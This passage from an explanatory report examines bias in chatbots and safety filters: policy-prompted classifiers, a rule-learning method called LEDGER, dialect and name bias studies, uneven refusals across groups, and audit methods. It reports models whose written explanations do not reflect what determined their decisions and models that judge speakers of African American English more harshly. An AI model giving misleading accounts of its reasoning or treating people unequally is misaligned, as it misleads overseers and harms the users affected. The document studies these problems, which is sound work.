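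Case B leaves less room for dispute because the definition includes flattering stereotypes. A small change makes the case much harder to decide: "Many women find care work rewarding, so nursing could be a wonderful choice for your daughter." One reader allows this under rule 3, since the first half is true and the second only makes a suggestion. Another blocks it under rule 6, because the word "so" bases the suggestion on the daughter's sex. Both readings fit the policy, so the company would have to decide which one it agrees with before adding a rule for sentences like this.

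### Definitions and decisions

Chance and Chang's audit tests whether a model judges slurs better when given definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory. Chance and Chang ran several systems on the posts, first with only a description of the task, then with the definitions added.

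The definitions raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems, including GPT-4o and ShieldGemma, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Even the better systems agreed only weakly with the community members. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where zero is chance agreement. Nearly every system did worse than chance on the slur reclaimed by Black speakers.

When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the average violation score fell by 0.06 for derogatory uses as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones. A higher threshold could have achieved part of the gain without any new wording.

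The models' explanations changed more than their decisions. After the researchers added the definitions, "reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*. An explanation that repeats the language of a company's policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy determined the decision. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given.

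Chance and Chang treated Llama Guard 3 as a system that prompts can't steer, and they didn't edit its categories. Meta lets developers edit them, so this part of the audit probably understates what a determined deployer could do. Editing them would probably help only modestly, though, since Llama Guard 3 missed 44% of biased texts even when Majumdar and colleagues gave it a written policy on bias.

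### Learning exceptions from mistakes

A developer can have a model learn extra rules from its errors instead of asking a person to foresee every hard case. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes one such method, LEDGER, which adds a separate list of about ten rules and leaves the official policy and the classifying model unchanged.

The classifying model (Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in most tests) first classifies 240 to 480 labelled examples using only the official policy. A stronger model then examines the mistakes, along with examples the first model got right, and drafts rules, each with a condition, a verdict and a clause that begins "do not apply when". The classifying model classifies the examples again and cites the rules it used. LEDGER counts how many errors each rule fixed and how many correct verdicts it made wrong, then keeps reliable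 rules, revises doubtful ones and deletes unused or harmful ones.

Each section of the policy has two tiers of rules. The first contains exceptions, which usually move a text to a milder category or declare it harmless, and the second contains violations. The model is supposed to check the exceptions first because both kinds of rule often match the same words. For example, Case D contains "immigrants are lazy", which could easily match a violation rule about demeaning claims. If the model starts with an exception for people who condemn bigotry, it can pass the text before reaching that rule. The clause "do not apply when" keeps the exception from covering someone who quotes an insult with approval.

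An unordered list of rules can make a classifier less accurate. On 500 test posts from HateXplain, the collection of hateful, offensive and ordinary posts, a simple list of rules written from the model's errors fixed 89 mistakes but introduced 96 new ones, lowering accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. LEDGER fixed 79 and introduced 37, raising accuracy by 8.4 points.

The comparison doesn't prove that the order of the rules made the difference, because the simple list also lacked the "do not apply when" clauses and any check against correct verdicts. A third method, in which the stronger model repeatedly rewrote the whole list, fixed 68 errors and introduced 27. Its net gain was one post smaller than LEDGER's, but it produced more false alarms about protected groups.

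The main results use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For the two collections of posts, the last column shows how often the model applied the label "hateful" to posts that mentioned a protected group but weren't hate speech.

| Collection | Macro-F1, policy alone | Macro-F1 with LEDGER | Gain in points | False alarms, before and after |
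|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 58.9 | 68.4 | 9.5 | 40.9% → 16.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 69.5 | 73.7 | 4.2 | 7.4% → 18.5% |
| Online terms of service | 74.9 | 86.0 | 11.1 | 19.1% → 9.8% |

The fall of 24.1 percentage points on HateXplain is the most encouraging result, but it was uneven across groups. False alarms disappeared for posts about women, gay people and refugees, but fell only from nine of 11 to seven of 11 for posts about Jewish people. In the terms of service, the "groups" are topics such as liability and termination, so the improvement there does not concern protected groups.

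The result on Social Bias Frames is the weakest, and it matters most for implied stereotypes because that collection includes many. False alarms rose from two posts to five out of 27. These numbers are too small to establish the size of the increase, but they don't support the idea that LEDGER makes filters fairer everywhere. The policy alone had mostly erred by missing bias, so LEDGER added more violation rules. A version designed to allow no increase in false alarms still produced four, and its macro-F1 of 69.0 was slightly below that of the policy alone.

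Part of the improvement on HateXplain also depends on the difference between "hate speech" and "offensive". One exception moves "cultural or socioeconomic stereotyping" into the offensive class if the post doesn't incite violence, use severe racial slurs or treat people as subhuman. This exception corrected 14 false alarms in training, more than any other rule, but fewer than half of the verdicts that cited it were right. A deployer that blocks both hateful and offensive replies would gain nothing from moving a reply between those classes.

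Badhe and Tiwari tested LEDGER on English social media posts and contract clauses, not on chatbot replies. The rules transferred to two other classifying models without further training, raising macro-F1 on HateXplain by 6.6 and 15.0 points. That is good evidence that the rules don't depend on one particular model, but going from these texts to a polite chatbot reply about nursing is a bigger change than switching models.

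### Who writes the definition

LEDGER derives its rules from labels, so whoever chose the labels influenced its definition of hate speech. It learned from HateXplain to treat some stereotyping as merely offensive, but it learned from Social Bias Frames, whose official policy mentions stereotypes, to label jokes that invoke derogatory stereotypes as hate speech. Each set of rules fits the data it came from, so more training on either dataset would not show which is right.

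A vendor, a standards group or the deployer can write the policy's definitions. Llama Guard 3's categories come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, whose working group includes companies, academics and civil society organisations. OpenAI lets developers who use gpt-oss-safeguard choose their own definitions. A charity for immigrants can then write a stricter rule on claims about immigrants than a general-purpose chatbot needs, which seems sensible. But this also lets a company that wants to limit complaints and costs decide what counts as a failure.

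Including the word "negative" in a policy can greatly change the reported results. Suppose 40 of 1,000 replies contain a stereotype, 15 of them negative and 25 flattering or neutral, and a filter catches 12 of the negative ones and none of the others. If the policy forbids only "negative stereotypes", the company can report that the filter catches 80% of violations. Under the sample policy, which covers all 40 replies, the same filter catches 30%.

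Companies could write quite different policies and each describe theirs as a ban on stereotyping. A company that mainly worries about embarrassing screenshots of its chatbot has little reason to ban flattering stereotypes. One that sells to American federal agencies may want a broad exception for accurate statistics, given the government's rules on ideological neutrality. A careers service that wants to treat women fairly has good reason to include rule 6, even if it means more rewritten replies.

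Consulting the people the stereotypes describe would help, and Badhe and Tiwari recommend that experts and affected people review learned rules before a company uses them. But consultation won't settle every case, because some women will probably find the revised sentence about care work harmless while others find it limiting.

A written policy at least lets outsiders see the definition it uses, if the deployer publishes it. Critics can object to the word "negative" or propose another exception, and researchers can test the filter against a definition they prefer.

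## Unequal treatment that no single reply shows

Even a filter with an excellent written policy couldn't catch case E, in which the chatbot suggests nursing to Anna and medicine to Peter. A filter checks each exchange separately, but unequal treatment is a difference in how often two groups get each kind of reply, which no single exchange can show.

### Two thousand reference letters

Suppose managers ask a chatbot for reference letters for 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally good records. The word "brilliant" appears in 60% of the men's letters and 40% of the women's. Every letter is polite and favourable, so a toxicity filter passes all 2,000 and leaves the gap unchanged.

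No sensible rule for judging letters one at a time would help. Blocking every letter without "brilliant" would also block 400 of the men's letters. Adding the word to 200 more of the women's letters would close the gap, but nothing in the 600 women's letters that lack it shows which 200 to change.

Comparing one man's letter with one woman's doesn't reveal much either. There is a 36% chance that only the man's letter contains the word, a 16% chance that only the woman's does, and a 48% chance that both or neither do. An auditor would need just under 100 letters per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point gap, and about 39,000 per group for the same chance of detecting a one-point gap.

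A filter can also widen the gap. Suppose it wrongly blocks 2% of the men's letters and 10% of the women's, perhaps because more of the women worked in sexual health or with victims of abuse. Suppose also that it blocks letters with and without "brilliant" equally often.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters requested | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Letters delivered | 980 | 900 | 8 points |
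| People who get a "brilliant" letter | 588 | 360 | 22.8 points |

An auditor who read only the delivered letters would still find "brilliant" in 60% and 40% of them. The 100 women and 20 men who got no letter wouldn't appear in the sample.

### Who gets refused

Real chatbots also refuse some groups more than others, though the refusals often come from the model rather than a separate filter. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, two small open models responded to the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. They refused more often when the user began by saying he was a Black man, but almost never when he wrote in African American English without stating his race.

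The models refused dialect requests less often, whereas the filters described earlier flag the dialect too often. The replies to dialect requests were also more negative, especially about politics and religion, so fewer refusals weren't purely a benefit. However, the researchers wrote the single-sentence dialect request themselves, so the result is weak evidence about how the models treat people who really speak that way.

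Refusals can also protect some groups more than others. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) turned requests for demeaning text from an existing data set into 800 templates and inserted each of 41 groups into every template, making 32,800 prompts. An ideal model would have refused them all, but GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused more often when the target was Mexicans, Jews or Muslims than when it was Americans, Canadians or Taoists. Gemini and Llama also refused more requests about transgender people than about men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

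One could defend some of this unequal treatment, since demeaning text about a persecuted group may do more damage than a joke about Canadians. Still, a chatbot that declines to list stereotypes about Mexicans and then lists them for the French is applying its rule unevenly. A good output filter could catch each of those lists, but showing that the French were getting less protection would require comparing the replies to the matched prompts.

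### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment without offensive words comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave language models tweets in African American English and standard American English. Some were translations of each other, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am" in place of "I be".

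The prompts never mentioned race. A typical one read "a person who says [tweet] tends to be". The researchers then measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4.

The models linked African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was one text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

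No court would decide a case this way, so these percentages don't predict actual sentencing. They also combine results from the translated pairs with results from unrelated tweets, which differed in subject as well as dialect. The two sets still gave consistent results.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes, such as "brilliant", but their stereotypes about speakers of the dialect were all negative. To measure the effect of training with human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had no such training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans had an average favourability of 0.22 in GPT-3 and 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of the dialect, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, which isn't a significant difference. A toxicity filter would have had less to block in GPT-3.5,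 although that model was about as prejudiced against speakers of the dialect as GPT-3.

### Newer models

Models from 2025 still do this. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about short texts in both dialects. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call the African American English version professional, 31 points less likely to call its writer hireable, and 18 points less likely to call the writer intelligent, even though the content was identical. The gaps in hireability and intelligence are harder to defend than the gap in professionalism, which could be defended as a fair description of office conventions.

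In Törnberg's test with names, the hiring result was reversed. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points for Black names and 8 for Arab names. An employer who tested only names would conclude that the model mildly favoured minority applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that auditors most often look for. The dialect test used only 35 pairs of texts, but every model's hiring ratings differed in the same direction.

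The bias may be worse when a model compares people. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate matched pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between dialects were generally larger when a model rated both tweets together than when it rated them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to choose between two applicants may therefore get a more biased answer than tests on one applicant at a time would suggest.

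Naming the dialect often widened the gap. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, report the same for seven German dialects in ten models, including GPT-5 mini. Hofmann and colleagues had found that models are more positive when a group is named, but they named a racial group, while the later studies named a dialect. Developers have probably worked harder to stop models from insulting African Americans than to stop them from disparaging Bavarian.

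### The same question under another name

OpenAI's study of its own chatbots (Eloundou et al.) is more reassuring. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. The researchers took the first messages of real conversations, generated replies for users with typically male and female names, and used GPT-4o to check each pair for harmful stereotypes. They didn't tell GPT-4o which reply was for whom. In early trials where they did, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the names.

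In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo when users asked for a story. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of the replies. Models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less of this bias after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred replies, than before it.

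These rates are low, but at 0.1%, a million pairs of replies would still include 1,000 more stereotyped pairs than reversed ones. The figures for race are less reliable than those for gender, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. OpenAI was also studying its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the exact test because it used private chats.

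*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test that used photographs instead of names. The researchers attached a picture of the supposed user to unrelated requests, such as a request for a story about an imaginary person. They compared the characters' jobs and personalities across groups, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100. GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race, compared with 26.3 and 21.2 for GPT-4o. All 20 models showed some bias, and mechanics were more common in stories for men and nurses in stories for women. Part of each score is probably random variation, since each group had only 500 stories. When the models answered exam questions, accuracy hardly differed between groups.

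### Bias in solving puzzles

Stereotypes can also affect tasks that have a single correct answer. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* used puzzles in which a model works out from clues who has which job, food or train. Each puzzle had three versions with the same logic. One used neutral labels such as "Person A", one had a solution that fits gender stereotypes (Alice is the nurse and Ben the doctor), and one had a solution that reverses those stereotypes. The table shows the share of the smallest puzzles that each model solved completely.

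| Model | Neutral | Fits the stereotype | Reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.0% | 67.3% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.4% | 59.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.6% | 53.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to be unbiased | 48.0% | 56.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to reason step by step | 73.8% | 71.0% | 68.1% |

Telling Llama to be unbiased didn't help. Telling it to reason step by step nearly eliminated the gap here but helped less on larger puzzles.

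Llama Guard 4 flagged almost none of Llama's solutions to the larger puzzles, even though the researchers had told it to look for implicit bias. On its own, a solution that wrongly makes Alice the nurse is just a wrong answer. The bias is that Llama makes such mistakes more often when the correct answer goes against the stereotype.

### Matched prompts

All these studies use some form of matched prompt, changing only the group in the request. A deployer can run the same kind of test before launch with its own typical questions. For example, a careers service could send 200 real questions under women's and men's names, repeat each one several times, and compare the jobs and salaries in the replies.

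The result depends on how the prompt signals the user's group. Törnberg, for example, found opposite results for names and dialect. Small changes in wording can also matter. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of teaching and engineering projects varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". A careful audit therefore needs many questions and many replies to each.

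Safety training also makes unequal treatment harder to detect, because auditors can't compare answers when a model refuses the question. Hirota and colleagues sampled questions from four older tests that ask about the person in a picture. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at least 81%.

Refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is. *SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to choose between people of different social classes, for instance for a job. The share of biased answers ranged from 0.4% to 34%, and the lowest rates came from Anthropic's models, which refused more than 80% of the questions. Refusing such a question is a good answer, but it is little evidence of how the model advises a working-class user who never mentions class. The researchers, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI,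 also report that indirect clues to class, such as a neighbourhood, produced biased answers without triggering refusals.

### Audits of real conversations

A deployer can instead compare the replies that different groups received in a sample of real conversations, which covers questions that nobody thought to test. But people in different groups also ask different things. If more women than men ask the careers service about nursing, women will get more replies about nursing even from an even-handed chatbot. OpenAI dealt with this by replaying the same message under different names. It used only the first message of each chat, since a different reply would have led the user to write something else next.

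To compare groups, deployers also need to know which users belong to them, and most don't. They can guess from names, which is unreliable, or ask users for their race or sexuality, which many people would reasonably refuse to tell a bank's chatbot. OpenAI removed personal details from the chats, used a language model for most of the reading, and published only general figures from the private chats. These precautions protected users but also prevent outsiders from checking the results.

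### Following what happens to people

Outcome monitoring tracks what happens to users after they receive the replies. The careers service could ask users six months later what salary they requested and what they were offered. Their answers would be much closer to the harm that matters than the wording of the replies is, and could reveal a problem even if no auditor had thought to count the wording involved.

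It is also slow, many users won't answer, and those who do may not be typical. The cause of a difference is hard to establish too. Women might get lower offers because of the chatbot's advice or their employers, or because they applied for different jobs. A service could learn more by giving randomly chosen users a version of the chatbot that never receives their names, then comparing the gap between men's and women's offers in the two versions.

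### When a difference is unjustified

None of these methods can determine whether a difference is wrong. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) describes several definitions of fairness and calls each reasonable. Group fairness compares the replies that different groups get to similar prompts. Counterfactual fairness concerns whether one person's reply would change if only their group changed.

The counterfactual test and the comparison between men and women can give conflicting results. Suppose the managers had mentioned more prizes when they requested letters for men, and the chatbot wrote "brilliant" whenever a request mentioned a prize. Changing only the name on a request would not change the letter, so the chatbot would pass the counterfactual test, but "brilliant" would still appear more often in letters for men. Whether the chatbot ought to correct for what the managers left out is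 a moral question as much as a technical one.

Some differences are clearly useful, such as medical advice that accounts for women's higher risk of osteoporosis. Others are harder to judge. OpenAI's study counted some restaurant recommendations as harmful stereotypes, such as suggesting an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Some users might welcome the suggestion, but a name is weak evidence of what someone wants to eat. Hirota and colleagues ignored the gender of the characters in a story, since a user might like a hero who resembles them, and counted only traits such as the character's job.

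A deployer can sometimes prevent unequal treatment by withholding details that reveal a person's group from the chatbot. If the chatbot writes every reference letter for "the candidate" and other software adds the name and pronouns afterwards, identical requests will produce "brilliant" equally often for men and women. This wouldn't help when a user's dialect reveals their group, because the chatbot has to read the message to answer it.
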